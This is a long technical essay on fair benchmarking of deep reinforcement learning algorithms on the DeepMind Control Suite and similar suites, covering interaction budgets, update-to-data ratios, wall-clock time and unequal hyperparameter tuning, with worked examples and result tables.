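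Tiered budgets also give researchers another choice, which they usually make when they already know their own algorithm's learning curve. Thirty million steps is enough for DrQ-v2 to solve humanoid tasks, but an algorithm that needed forty million would have appeared to fail. Nothing suggests that Yarats and colleagues chose the budget to suit DrQ-v2, and DreamerV2's earlier result gave them independent grounds for it. Still, a budget is more credible if researchers take it from an earlier paper or fix it before they run the final comparison.

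### What a single budget loses

Hafner and colleagues gave each of their 20 pixel tasks a budget of one million steps. Two of these are quadruped tasks, which the DrQ-v2 scheme places in its medium tier with a budget of three million. Hafner and colleagues report that the new Dreamer outperforms DrQ-v2 on this benchmark, but on the quadruped tasks the comparison ends after a third of the training that DrQ-v2's designers had planned. Both algorithms get the same amount of data, so the result is good evidence about early learning. It doesn't show whether DrQ-v2 would have caught up by three million steps.

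Stopping a run early can also interfere with settings that depend on its length. On humanoid tasks, DrQ-v2 lowers the standard deviation of its exploration noise from 1.0 to 0.1 over two million steps. After one million environment steps, the standard deviation would still be 0.55, or 0.775 if the schedule counts actor steps. The agent would still be exploring heavily because its designers planned for 29 million more steps, so a fair test at one million steps would need a shorter schedule.

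The middle of a long run doesn't reliably show how an algorithm would perform with a smaller budget. In the 2018 experiments, A3C's learning rate fell linearly to zero over training. Halfway through, the rate was still half its initial value, whereas in a run planned for half the length it would already have reached zero. The two runs could therefore have different returns after the same number of steps.

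A single short budget takes little compute, needs no difficulty labels, and prevents anyone from adjusting the budget to favour an algorithm on a particular task. Lee and colleagues covered 57 tasks this way, including the Control Suite's humanoid and dog tasks. A low score on the humanoid is a valid measure of how much an algorithm can learn from a million samples. It is misleading only if readers take it as the limit of what the algorithm can do on that task.

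A comparison can be more convincing with unequal budgets than with equal ones if the algorithm given less data scores higher. On DMLab, a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, Hafner and colleagues could run only 100 million steps, at which the published algorithms did poorly. They therefore compared Dreamer at 100 million steps with the older algorithms at one billion. Dreamer scored higher with a tenth of the data, so the difference in budgets can't explain its lead. If it had scored lower, the comparison would have shown very little. Hafner and colleagues also point out that the older algorithms were not designed for data efficiency, which matters when using the result to estimate how many times more efficient Dreamer is.

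### When the budget decides the winner

In the first published results on the Control Suite, the ranking of algorithms already depends on the interaction budget. Tassa and colleagues plotted the mean return over all tasks for A3C, DDPG and D4PG learning from features. D4PG was the best of the three overall, but DDPG was more data-efficient during the first ten million environment steps. Most of the later budgets in the table are below ten million. If the 2018 study had stopped at four million steps, as the 2022 Acme experiments did, DDPG would have looked like the better algorithm.

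DDPG's early lead was probably due to the way Tassa and colleagues ran D4PG. D4PG had 32 actors collecting experience at once, and all of their steps counted towards the total, while DDPG had one. The actors supplied data faster than the learner could make good use of it, so D4PG used steps inefficiently but learned quickly in wall-clock time. Tassa and colleagues wrote that D4PG could overtake DDPG in data efficiency with fewer actors, although they did not publish the experiment. If they were right, DDPG's early lead came from the number of actors D4PG used and did not reflect a weakness of the D4PG algorithm.

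The same paper has two tables of final returns, one after 100 million training steps and the other after 24 hours of training. The algorithms' rankings in the two tables are nearly opposite on cart-pole swing-up from features.

| Algorithm | Return after 100 million steps | Return after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 845.5 | 836.1 |
| A3C | 558.4 | 881.4 |
| DDPG | 521.7 | 855.6 |

D4PG leads A3C by 287 points in the first column and trails it by 45 in the second. The standard errors are below 7 in the first column and below 2 in the second, so these gaps are more than noise between test episodes. The second column limits time instead of steps, and the algorithms generate steps at different speeds, so the columns don't compare a small step budget with a large one. An algorithm has to average 1,157 steps per second to complete 100 million in a day. A3C, with its 32 workers, probably took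 well over 100 million steps, since its score after 24 hours was higher on 27 of the 28 tasks and unchanged on the other.

Reversals of this size were rare. Among the agents that learned from features, D4PG had the highest score on 21 of the 28 tasks under both limits. On cart-pole balance, A3C went from 15 points behind D4PG to 16 ahead. The top-scoring agent also changed on the pendulum and the point mass, but by less than the standard error. The choice of limit made little difference to how D4PG compared overall, but it could have changed the conclusions of anyone who tested only on cart-poles.

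### Alternatives to one cut-off

A score at the end of the budget uses one point of the learning curve and ignores the rest. One alternative is the area under the curve, which people usually divide by the budget $B$ to get the average height:

$$\bar{G}_A(k) = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B G_A(k,n)\,dn$$

Here $G_A(k,n)$ is again the average return of algorithm $A$ on task $k$ after $n$ environment steps. In practice, the integral is close to the mean of evenly spaced evaluations. An algorithm scores higher by learning early as well as by reaching a high final return.

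Another option is to fix a return and count the steps an algorithm needs to reach it. DrQ-v2 uses this measure, sample complexity, to sort tasks by difficulty, but here it is used to compare algorithms. The result is a number of steps, so "B needs twice as much data as A" means that B takes twice as many steps to reach the chosen return.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure can change a comparison. Algorithm A's return climbs steadily to 600 in the first 200,000 steps and stays there. Algorithm B's return climbs steadily to 900 over a million steps and stays there.

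| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at 500,000 steps | 600 | 450 | A |
| Return at 1 million steps | 600 | 900 | B |
| Average height up to 1 million steps | 540 | 450 | A |
| Average height up to 3 million steps | 580 | 750 | B |
| Steps to reach a return of 500 | 167,000 | 556,000 | A |
| Steps to reach a return of 700 | Never | 778,000 | B |

Comparisons based on the area under the learning curve still depend on the budget. The result changes at 1.3 million steps when algorithms are compared by the curve's average height, and at about 670,000 when they are compared by the return at the cut-off. Counting steps to a threshold requires choosing a target return, and it also requires a budget, because somebody has to decide when to give up on a run that never reaches the target.

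Affinita and colleagues used a measure of this kind called "steps to bar". For each task, they set the bar at 75 per cent of the best final return of any method, where final return was averaged over the last fifth of training. They then counted the environment steps until a run first reached the bar. In the medians, they counted runs that never reached it as 20 million steps, the full budget. On the 25 Control Suite tasks, the median was 4.8 million steps for their method and 10.1 million for PPO.

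Counting failed runs at the cap is better than leaving them out, because leaving them out would reward an algorithm for failing on the tasks where it is slow. But the cap understates how far behind a failing algorithm is. If runs in the made-up example stopped at a million steps, A would be counted as reaching a return of 700 at one million steps, against B's 778,000. It would appear to need about 29 per cent more data, although no amount of data would get it there. Using the median limits this distortion as long as fewer than half of the runs fail. Affinita and colleagues also tested on nine tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with discrete actions. PPO reached the bar on only three of them, so its median there is 20 million, which is the cap and not an estimate of how long PPO would take.

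A relative bar also makes an algorithm's result depend on its competitors. If A and B both train for three million steps and B achieves the best final return, 900, the bar is 675, which A never reaches. Without B in the study, the bar falls to 450, and A reaches it after 150,000 steps. A fixed return for each task would avoid this, but choosing one raises the same problem as the acrobot did for the difficulty tiers, since nobody knows the best possible return on most tasks.

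The MiniGrid results show why a measure of learning speed should be reported with a final score. One competing method first trained the learner to copy the expert's actions and then continued with PPO. It reached the bar in a median of 4.3 million steps, the fewest of the eight methods, against 7.8 million for the method that Affinita and colleagues proposed. But its final return, as a share of the best method's on each task, averaged only 65 per cent, against 96 per cent for theirs, because it collapsed on three of the larger grids. Those failures were a minority, so they did not show in the median.

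## Learning updates and computation under an equal data budget

Under an equal interaction budget, each algorithm collects the same amount of experience but may use a different amount of computation to learn from it. Over one million steps, one algorithm might update a small network once every eight steps while another updates a large network ten times per step. If the second achieves a higher return, the reason may be a better learning method or only more computation.

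### What an equal number of steps leaves open

Algorithms with a replay buffer learn through gradient updates. For each update, the learner draws a batch of stored transitions and shifts the network's weights slightly to reduce an error computed on that batch. The update-to-data ratio, $\sigma$, is the number of updates per step of interaction. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, estimate the computation in a training run as

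$$C \approx 10 \cdot N \cdot B \cdot \sigma \cdot D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $B$ the batch size and $D$ the number of steps. The factor of 10 covers the several passes through the network that each update requires. An equal data budget fixes only $D$. A network ten times as large that gets eight times as many updates takes 80 times the arithmetic on the same data.

The formula leaves out planning. TD-MPC2, for example, plans with a learned model of the environment, which takes more computation per decision than reading an action off a policy network. Neither planning nor the use of parallel actors changes the amount of data, but parallel actors collect it faster. The time a run takes depends on all of these choices, and on the hardware and the quality of the code.

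### Acme's rate limiter

When actors and learner run as separate processes, the ratio of learning to acting depends on how fast each runs, so a slow network connection can change it from one seed to the next. Hoffman and colleagues attribute much of the extra variance in such systems to differences in this ratio, and say the exact source is very hard to find. Acme therefore controls the ratio with a rate limiter in the replay buffer, which both processes have to use anyway.

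1. The researcher sets a samples-per-insert ratio $\rho$ and a tolerance around it.
2. The actors insert new transitions into the buffer, and the learner requests batches from it.
3. The limiter compares the number of transitions the learner has drawn with $\rho$ times the number the actors have inserted.
4. While the difference is within the tolerance, both processes run at full speed.
5. If the learner gets too far ahead, the buffer blocks its requests until the actors catch up. If the actors get too far ahead, the buffer blocks their insertions.

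Blocking leaves some hardware idle, but only for as long as it takes to restore the ratio.

Acme's default D4PG agent has a batch size of 256 and a samples-per-insert ratio of 32. Each new transition allows the learner to draw 32 stored ones, and an update takes 256, so the learner makes one update every $256/32 = 8$ acting steps. In general,

$$\sigma = \frac{\rho}{B}$$

which is 1/8 here. Over a million actor steps, the learner makes 125,000 updates and draws 32 million transitions, so it sees each one 32 times on average.

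### What happened when the ratio was fixed and when it varied

Hoffman and colleagues first kept the ratio fixed and changed the number of actors. They trained D4PG from features with one, two and four actors and averaged the curves over ten seeds. The curves were nearly identical when plotted against actor steps on all the highlighted tasks except "manipulator, bring ball", a very hard task in which an arm has to carry a ball to a target. Runs with more actors learned faster when plotted against time, which was measured in the learner from its first update, so interruptions to a run did not count. The speedup was larger when training from pixels with up to 16 actors, because each actor also had to render images and process them with a bigger network.

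The limiter prevents the oversupply of data that probably hurt D4PG's sample efficiency in the 2018 experiments. But it does not equalise computation between different agents, because updating a large network takes more computation than updating a small one.

In a second experiment, Hoffman and colleagues varied the ratio while keeping four actors and a buffer of one million items. They again used D4PG and ten seeds. The middle column is based on the assumption that the batch size stayed at 256.

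| Samples per insert | Updates | Result on humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (default) | One every 8 steps | Most efficient in the long run |
| 128 | One every 2 steps | Fastest at first, then settled on a worse solution |
| 512 | Two per step | Unstable |

On acrobot swing-up, performance kept improving as the ratio rose. At low ratios, the agent generally needed many more steps to reach the same return. Without a limiter, D4PG did about as well as at the default ratio of 32, but only because four actors happened to supply data at a suitable rate.

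Hoffman and colleagues suggested that the difference between the tasks comes from how much an action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. On the acrobot, the later policy matters little, so an agent can judge actions accurately and learn a lot from old data. On the humanoid, moving the ankle so that the body falls forward is good only if the hip later brings the other leg round to catch it. Data from an old policy, and estimates repeatedly fitted to that data, may therefore mislead the agent.

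This difference between the tasks is only one of degree, because the value of an action always depends on what comes next. The experiment also doesn't isolate the cause. Old data becomes more of a problem with a large buffer as well as a high ratio, and Hoffman and colleagues tested only one buffer size. Rybkin and colleagues later found that the best batch size and learning rate both fall as the update-to-data ratio rises. If the D4PG agent kept settings that suited a ratio of 32, those settings may have caused some of the instability at 512.

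If one samples-per-insert ratio had been fixed for every task, the choice of ratio would have affected D4PG's results. With the same amount of data, D4PG would have looked better on the acrobot and worse on the humanoid at 128 samples per insert than at 32.

### Wall-clock time in the DrQ-v2 comparison

In 2021, Yarats and colleagues complained that recent work had paid very little attention to computation, and that the resulting hardware requirements excluded researchers with modest means. They therefore compared training time as well as environment steps, running every algorithm on the same type of machine with a single V100 graphics processor. DrQ is the predecessor of DrQ-v2, and CURL is another algorithm that learns from pixels. The hours for DrQ-v2 are the published figures, and the others are calculated from the algorithms' speeds.

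| Algorithm | Environment steps per second | Hours for 1 million steps (easy) | Hours for 3 million (medium) | Hours for 30 million (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 96 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 86 |
| DrQ | 28 | 9.9 | 30 | 298 |
| DreamerV2 | 24 | 12 | 35 | 347 |
| CURL | 16 | 17 | 52 | 521 |

The comparison with DreamerV2 changed most when performance was plotted against time instead of steps. DreamerV2 had done better per step on several tasks, but DrQ-v2 came out ahead on time because DreamerV2 ran at a quarter of its speed. To finish first, DreamerV2 would have had to learn a task from less than a quarter of the data that DrQ-v2 used.

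These speeds depend on the code as well as the algorithms. Yarats and colleagues rewrote the routine that shifts the training images, which alone doubled the throughput, and they built a faster replay buffer. The same changes could have been made to DrQ without affecting how it learns, so the algorithms explain only part of the gap between 28 and 96 steps per second.

### More updates and larger critics

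Around 2020, spending more computation on the same data often made an agent worse. Many updates early in training tended to overfit the network to the agent's first experience, and larger networks could be unstable. In one test in *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), SAC with an ordinary network did worse on three humanoid tasks as the network grew from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, while SAC with the SimBa network kept improving. Giving two algorithms the same large network can therefore make a comparison unfair, since it may help one and harm the other.

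*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) presents BRO, an algorithm based on SAC that benefits from both a larger critic and more updates per step. Its critic has about five million weights, roughly seven times the usual size, and is updated ten times per step. To keep training stable, BRO normalises the signals inside the network, penalises large weights and periodically resets the networks to fresh random weights. The researchers also tested every combination of five critic sizes and five update ratios, with ten seeds each.

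A critic with 26 million weights and one update per step did significantly better than a small critic with 15 updates per step, and took a third of the time. If the small critic was the smallest one tested, with 0.55 million weights, the formula above gives the larger one about three times as much arithmetic. The larger critic was still faster because updates must run one after another, while a graphics processor can do much of the work inside a large network at once. "Equal computation" can therefore mean equal arithmetic or equal time, and the choice changes which agent had the larger budget here.

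An algorithm that needs less data doesn't always take longer to train. A faster version of BRO, with two updates per step, took about as long to train as ordinary SAC and scored far higher over 40 tasks. On the seven dog and humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 needed around 2.5 times as many steps to match the full version of BRO, which also ran about 25 per cent faster.

The SimbaV2 study by Lee and colleagues shows how much the update ratio can matter when every algorithm gets one million samples. They reported normalised scores for several algorithms at low ratios (at most 2) and high ratios (8 or more).

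| Algorithm | All 57 tasks, low ratio | All 57 tasks, high ratio | Dog and humanoid tasks, low ratio | Dog and humanoid tasks, high ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.693 | 0.767 |
| SimBa | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.706 | 0.720 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.892 | 0.911 | 0.729 | 0.769 |

Over all tasks, SimBa scores higher than BRO in both columns. But BRO at a high ratio beats SimBa at a low one, so a comparison using only those two results would have reversed the ranking. On the dog and humanoid tasks, the order changes even between the matched columns. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap there, so the data don't establish which algorithm is better. They do show that changing the ratio can make as much difference as changing the algorithm.

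SimbaV2's lead over BRO and SimBa is more secure. With one update per step it scored 0.848, higher than either of them scored at their high ratios, so extra updates can't explain the lead. On the easier Control Suite tasks, the higher ratio added no more than 0.01 to any of the three scores.

SimbaV2 usually makes two updates per step with batches of 256, which equals the 512 samples per insert at which D4PG was unstable on the humanoid in the 2020 experiment. SimbaV2 continued to improve up to eight updates per step on the dog and humanoid tasks, without any resets. The limit in the 2020 experiment must therefore have had a good deal to do with the agent as well as the humanoid.

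Algorithms that plan can also use more computation on the same amount of data. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, TD-MPC2 scored higher than SimBa in the 2024 study but used 2.5 times as much computation. Later results suggest that more updates would not have closed the gap. At a high update ratio, SimBa's HumanoidBench score rose from 0.606 to 0.657, which was still below TD-MPC2's 0.710, though the intervals around both scores were wide.

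### How data and computation trade off

If extra updates can replace some of the data, an algorithm's sample efficiency isn't a single number. Rybkin and colleagues measured how many steps an agent needs to reach a chosen return $J$ at different update ratios. They fitted the results with

$$D_J(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the amount of data that no number of updates can replace, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiments. As $\sigma$ rises, the agent needs less data, but each further increase saves less than the last. Computation usually rises at the same time, because the number of updates, $\sigma D_J(\sigma)$, grows. Plotting data against computation gives a curve on which nobody can reduce one without increasing the other.

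To choose a point on the curve, Rybkin and colleagues combine computation and data into one budget, $C + \delta D$, where $\delta$ is the weight of a step relative to computation. A made-up example shows how strongly the best ratio depends on $\delta$. Suppose that $D_{\min}$ is 200,000 steps, $\beta$ is 800,000 and $\alpha$ is 1. An update takes 5 milliseconds, a simulated step takes half a millisecond and a step on a robot takes 50 milliseconds. The agent alternates between acting and learning.

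| Updates per step | Steps needed | Updates needed | Hours in simulation | Hours on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 1,600,000 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 300,000 | 2,400,000 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 250,000 | 4,000,000 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

One update per step is the quickest of these settings in simulation but the slowest on the robot, where eight is the quickest. An equal-data comparison would favour 16 updates per step in both cases.

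The evidence for the formula comes from 12 tasks and three algorithms: SAC on Gym tasks, BRO on the Control Suite, and a method for massively parallel simulation on a single task. On the Gym tasks, Rybkin and colleagues fitted the curve without the most extreme ratios and then predicted the results at those ratios well. They kept the network size constant.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added network size to the formula as a second way to save data. On four tasks, using extra computation only to raise the update ratio took 1.26 times as much data, on average, as dividing it between updates and network size according to their fit. Enlarging only the network took 1.11 times as much. The best division differed between tasks, but many settings did nearly as well, and they suggest starting with a larger network and a modest increase in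 updates. The fitted formula was off by about 18 per cent when extrapolated to new settings, so it is better suited to planning experiments than to settling close comparisons.

When comparing algorithms, the curve matters more than its exact formula. A test at one million steps, with one update ratio and one network size per algorithm, measures only one point on each algorithm's curve. If the curves cross, algorithm A may be better when data is scarce and algorithm B when computation is scarce.

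### Where data is scarce and where time is scarce

A data budget is the right choice for a physical robot, because a faster processor can't speed up its steps. Extra updates are then a sensible way to learn more from the same data. Steps are also convenient for comparisons because a million steps are the same on any machine, whereas the amount of training done in an hour depends on the hardware.

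However, most tests of these algorithms take place in simulation, where engineers also train many robot policies mostly or entirely. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers train a policy in simulation, try it on the robot, correct the simulation where it was wrong and train again. They may repeat this many times, so the length of a training run determines how quickly they make progress. With a massively parallel simulator, the number of steps hardly matters. The researchers used an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, to train policies for two humanoid robots to walk over rough terrain. Training took 15 minutes, much less time than with PPO.

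One of their algorithms, FastTD3, came from an earlier study by Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025). It adapts TD3, a refinement of DDPG, to parallel simulation in suites such as MuJoCo Playground (2025). FastTD3 solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100 GPU, while earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks in that suite after 48 hours. It typically makes only 2, 4 or 8 learning updates for every 128 to 4,096 environment steps.

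FastTD3 can still reuse its data many times at such low ratios because its batches contain 32,768 transitions. Two updates per 4,096 steps draw 65,536 transitions, or 16 for each new one, which is half of Acme's default. Its number of updates per step, however, is about 250 times lower than Acme's. A paper that reports the update-to-data ratio without the batch size can therefore mislead readers about how heavily an algorithm uses its data.

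The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether more updates save time. With FastTD3, more updates reduced the number of steps but made training longer. In the later work on walking, more updates per simulation step usually made training faster, because simulating rough ground had become slow enough to hold up the learner. As in the made-up example, the best update ratio rises when steps take longer. The time simulation takes relative to learning can change from one terrain to another.

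Time is also harder to measure fairly than data. For the FastTD3 comparison, the researchers took the curves for SAC, TD-MPC2 and the third version of Dreamer from the benchmark's repository and interpolated the times from the 48-hour length of each run. Those runs may not have used comparable hardware, whereas the DrQ-v2 comparison ran every algorithm on the same kind of machine. Lower-precision arithmetic and compiled code also sped up FastTD3 by as much as 70 per cent without changing the algorithm. Such details could explain a 20 per cent gap in training time, but not a gap between three hours and 48.

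*FastDSAC* (2026) gives a relative time because absolute times depend on hardware. On nine tasks, FastDSAC took 22.28 hours in total, 10 per cent longer than FastTD3's 20.21. These hours differ from those in the original FastTD3 study because the hardware was different. The ratio between two algorithms' times on one setup is easier to carry over to another machine, though it may still change if one algorithm makes better use of the new processor. The ratio compares how long the runs lasted and doesn't show how soon each algorithm reached a useful return. That requires a learning curve plotted against time, which researchers can draw from the same runs as the usual curve against steps if they record the time at each evaluation.

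## Unequal tuning of the compared algorithms

Even when two algorithms receive the same data and computation, one may score higher because its developers worked harder to find good settings for it. A configuration is a full set of hyperparameter values, and tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one with the highest return. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 24 hyperparameters in PPO, excluding those that set the shape of its networks. Researchers also have no standard way to choose these values. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, they can use cross-validation, which tests each configuration on examples held back from training. Patterson and colleagues wrote in their 2023 guide to experiments that it is not obvious how to do this in reinforcement learning.

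### How one side gets more tuning

The developers of a new algorithm usually run it on the benchmark tasks many times before writing the paper and change whatever doesn't work. The older algorithms in the comparison, called baselines, often run with settings taken from elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes a comparison as biased if the new method was tuned extensively and the baseline runs at its defaults. A baseline's settings can also have been chosen for a different data budget. Rainbow looked worse than SimPLe at 100,000 steps until other researchers tuned it for a run of that length.

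Some papers copy a baseline's score from an earlier publication instead of running the baseline. The copied score depends on the tuning, code and simulator used in the earlier work. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* mentions cases in which researchers copied scores between versions of the same environment whose scores aren't directly comparable.

Algorithms can be unequally tuned even when they all use the same hyperparameter value. When Yarats and colleagues compared training times, they used a batch size of 256 for every agent to make the comparison fair. DrQ-v2 worked well with that size, but CURL and DrQ had originally used 512 to make training more stable. The smaller batch reduces the computation needed for each update of these two baselines, but it may also lower their returns.

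It isn't always clear which algorithms benefit from unequal tuning. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) replaced the policy improvement step in several existing algorithms, tuned the two hyperparameters this introduced, and kept the baselines' other settings. The new versions therefore got tuning that the baselines didn't get in this study, but their remaining settings had been chosen for the old step. The researchers note that tuning all the settings together might have improved the new versions further.

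### The steps that the budget leaves out

Suppose researchers try 50 configurations of a new algorithm for one million steps each, keep the best one and publish its learning curve over one million steps. The search took 50 million steps, but the reported budget is only one million. With three seeds per configuration, the search would have taken 150 million. On a robot that needs 50 milliseconds per step, one million steps take 14 hours and 50 million take 29 days.

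Such a search can create a lead between algorithms that are equally good. Suppose that a randomly chosen configuration of either A or B is equally likely to reach any return from 0 to 800. The best of $n$ configurations then has an expected return of

$$800 \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which gives the following values.

| Configurations tried | Expected best return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 5 | 667 |
| 10 | 727 |
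| 50 | 784 |

If A's developers try 50 configurations of A and one of B, A leads by 384 points on average. If they try ten of B, the lead shrinks to 57. The example exaggerates the problem, since a baseline's default settings are normally better than a random configuration. Still, the first few trials matter most, so even a small search for the baseline removes much of the bias.

Leaving the hyperparameter search out of the data budget is reasonable if later users can reuse its result. Someone who applies the winning configuration to a similar task needs only a million steps, but a new task that needs different settings requires another search. The reported budget is therefore more misleading for algorithms whose best settings change from task to task.

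### Tuning in the Control Suite and Acme papers

In the 2018 suite paper, Tassa and colleagues list grid-search values that give 168 combinations for A3C and 256 for DDPG, if the searches covered them all. For D4PG they mostly reused DDPG's settings, changing the batch size, the exploration noise and how a slower copy of the networks was updated. D4PG still had the best results on most tasks, so a larger search is unlikely to explain its lead. Tassa and colleagues used the same configuration across tasks and expected that tuning for each task separately would raise the scores, so they did not present the results as upper bounds.

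Hoffman and colleagues made "reasonable efforts" to tune the defaults of the agents in their 2020 Acme paper for Control Suite tasks with state features. An Acme agent run with these defaults as a baseline on those tasks is therefore already tuned, but the same defaults may put it at a disadvantage on another benchmark.

For the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers searched for configurations whose performance was reasonably consistent with published results. This is a good way to check that code works, but it doesn't equalise tuning, because each algorithm's target depends on how well earlier authors had tuned it. The researchers then kept one configuration per algorithm, with the small exception that D4PG used different value ranges for the Control Suite and the Gym tasks. D4PG's critic predicts how likely the return is to fall in each part of a fixed range, so the range has to fit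 the rewards. Control Suite rewards are at most 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted return can't exceed 100, whereas Gym rewards have no such common limit.

### Settings that depend on the task or its tier

Yarats and colleagues describe their hyperparameter search for DrQ-v2 as extensive. They tested the main design choices on three control tasks and say the algorithm's speed made the humanoid results possible by letting them investigate many variations. A fast algorithm is easier to tune, so part of its higher return may come from extra trials that a slower competitor's developers couldn't run.

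They tried to keep the settings identical across tasks, but made exceptions for six of the 24.

| Tasks | Default setting | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Walker stand, walk and run | Batch size 256, three-step returns | Batch size 512, one-step returns |
| Quadruped run | Replay buffer of 1 million | Replay buffer of 100,000 |
| Humanoid stand and walk | Learning rate 0.0001, 50 image features | Learning rate 0.00008, 100 image features |

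The number of steps in a return is the number of actual rewards the critic's training target includes before it relies on an estimate. The paper argues for three-step returns and a larger buffer, but it doesn't use three-step returns on the walker tasks or the larger buffer on "quadruped, run". It doesn't give scores for these tasks at the default settings, so readers can't tell how much the exceptions helped.

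The tier labels affect all 24 tasks, because they set how slowly DrQ-v2 reduces its exploration noise. Since the tiers reflect how much training a task needs, the label gives DrQ-v2 a rough indication of how long to keep exploring. An agent facing a new task would not have this information. After 100,000 steps, the standard deviation of the noise has fallen from 1.0 to 0.1 under the easy schedule, but only to 0.955 under the hard one. With the easy schedule on a humanoid task, the agent would reduce its exploration noise to the minimum after 100 of its 30,000 episodes. An algorithm with a single schedule has to compromise between these cases.

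Yarats and colleagues disclose the schedules, so anyone can check how much they matter by running DrQ-v2 with one schedule on every task. Another option is to make the schedule a fixed share of the interaction budget, which may be given to every algorithm in advance. The existing schedules last for 10, 17 and 7 per cent of the three budgets, so a uniform 10 per cent would be fairly close. The budget would still reveal some information about a task's tier, because it also depends on the tier, but that information would be equally available to every competing algorithm.

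### How much tuning changes the results

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied 11 hyperparameters of PPO, 7 of SAC and 8 of DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions. They used small control problems, grid worlds and three running tasks from Brax, a physics simulator for graphics processors, with five seeds per setting. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within the best value's standard deviation in only 7 of 126 comparisons. Researchers rarely tune PPO's clip range, which limits the size of policy updates, yet it determined whether the agent succeeded on the ant task.

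The same study shows that the number of trials is a poor measure of how well someone tuned an algorithm. On three games from the Procgen benchmark, the published settings of the IDAAC algorithm came from 810 runs. Eimer and colleagues searched again with a budget of 64 runs, using DEHB, a tool that tests many configurations in short runs and continues only the promising ones. The configurations it found had an average rank of 1.0 on fresh seeds, against 1.3 for the published ones. Two groups could therefore report equal numbers of trials and still have tuned their algorithms unequally.

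Tuning can also pick a configuration that did well only by luck on the seeds used in the search. When DEHB tuned PPO on Gym's Acrobot with one seed, the chosen configuration scored 71 in the search and 341 on new seeds, where lower is better. The configuration chosen by random search scored 78 in the search and 137 on new seeds. If a paper reports the new algorithm on its tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones, some of the new algorithm's lead comes from this luck.

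Adkins and colleagues wanted to know how much of an algorithm's score depends on tuning it separately for each task. They first rescaled the scores on each task so that 0 and 1 marked the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed results. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the rescaled score of configuration $h$ on task $e$, averaged over seeds. For a set $E$ of tasks, the sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

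Sensitivity is the mean score with the best configuration for each task minus the mean score of the best single configuration. Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.3 on the second, while another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning per task gives a mean of 0.85 and the best single configuration gives 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

They applied this to PPO and six variants of it on five Brax tasks, with 625 configurations of four hyperparameters and 200 runs of each, for a total of 4.3 million runs. The variants rescale the numbers PPO learns from, which some people expected to make it easier to tune. None clearly raised the tuned score while lowering the sensitivity. Three variants rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and all three raised both the score and the sensitivity.

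In two of these, both from DreamerV3, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score, which by the formula means that their best single configuration scored lower than plain PPO's. They would therefore look better than plain PPO if each task were tuned separately, but worse if one configuration were used for all tasks. The result comes from five fairly similar tasks and a very wide range of settings, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

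*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* provides the largest recent evidence, from algorithms that learn from stored data. It covers about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets, the researchers also ran the original code of several algorithms with its authors' settings or the closest available ones. IQL ranked below BCQ in the original versions and above it after tuning. The code changed along with the settings, so tuning may not account for the whole reversal. In continuous control, most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search long enough to find good policies can therefore still be too short to compare algorithms reliably.

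### Equal search budgets

The most direct remedy is to tune every algorithm equally thoroughly. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the new method and the baselines the same tuning budget and search space, then testing the chosen configurations on seeds not used in the search. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that can consult an existing policy, every method got 30 trials with the same search tool. Each trial trained 20 seeds for a million steps unless the tool stopped it early as unpromising. The researchers then ran the winning configurations on 100 new seeds, or 50 for the "cheetah, run" task.

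Without early stopping, one such search would take 600 million steps. Searches are even less practical on the hard tier. At the speeds Yarats and colleagues measured, 50 single-seed trials on one humanoid task would take six months on one graphics processor for DrQ-v2 and two years for DreamerV2.

"Equal" tuning is also ambiguous because the algorithms differ in speed. A DreamerV2 trial takes four times as much computing time as a DrQ-v2 trial, so the two can have equal numbers of trials or equal computing time, but not both. Algorithms with more hyperparameters also have a larger space to search in the same number of trials. In the 2026 study, the new method had two more hyperparameters to search than the baselines, so an equal number of trials may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

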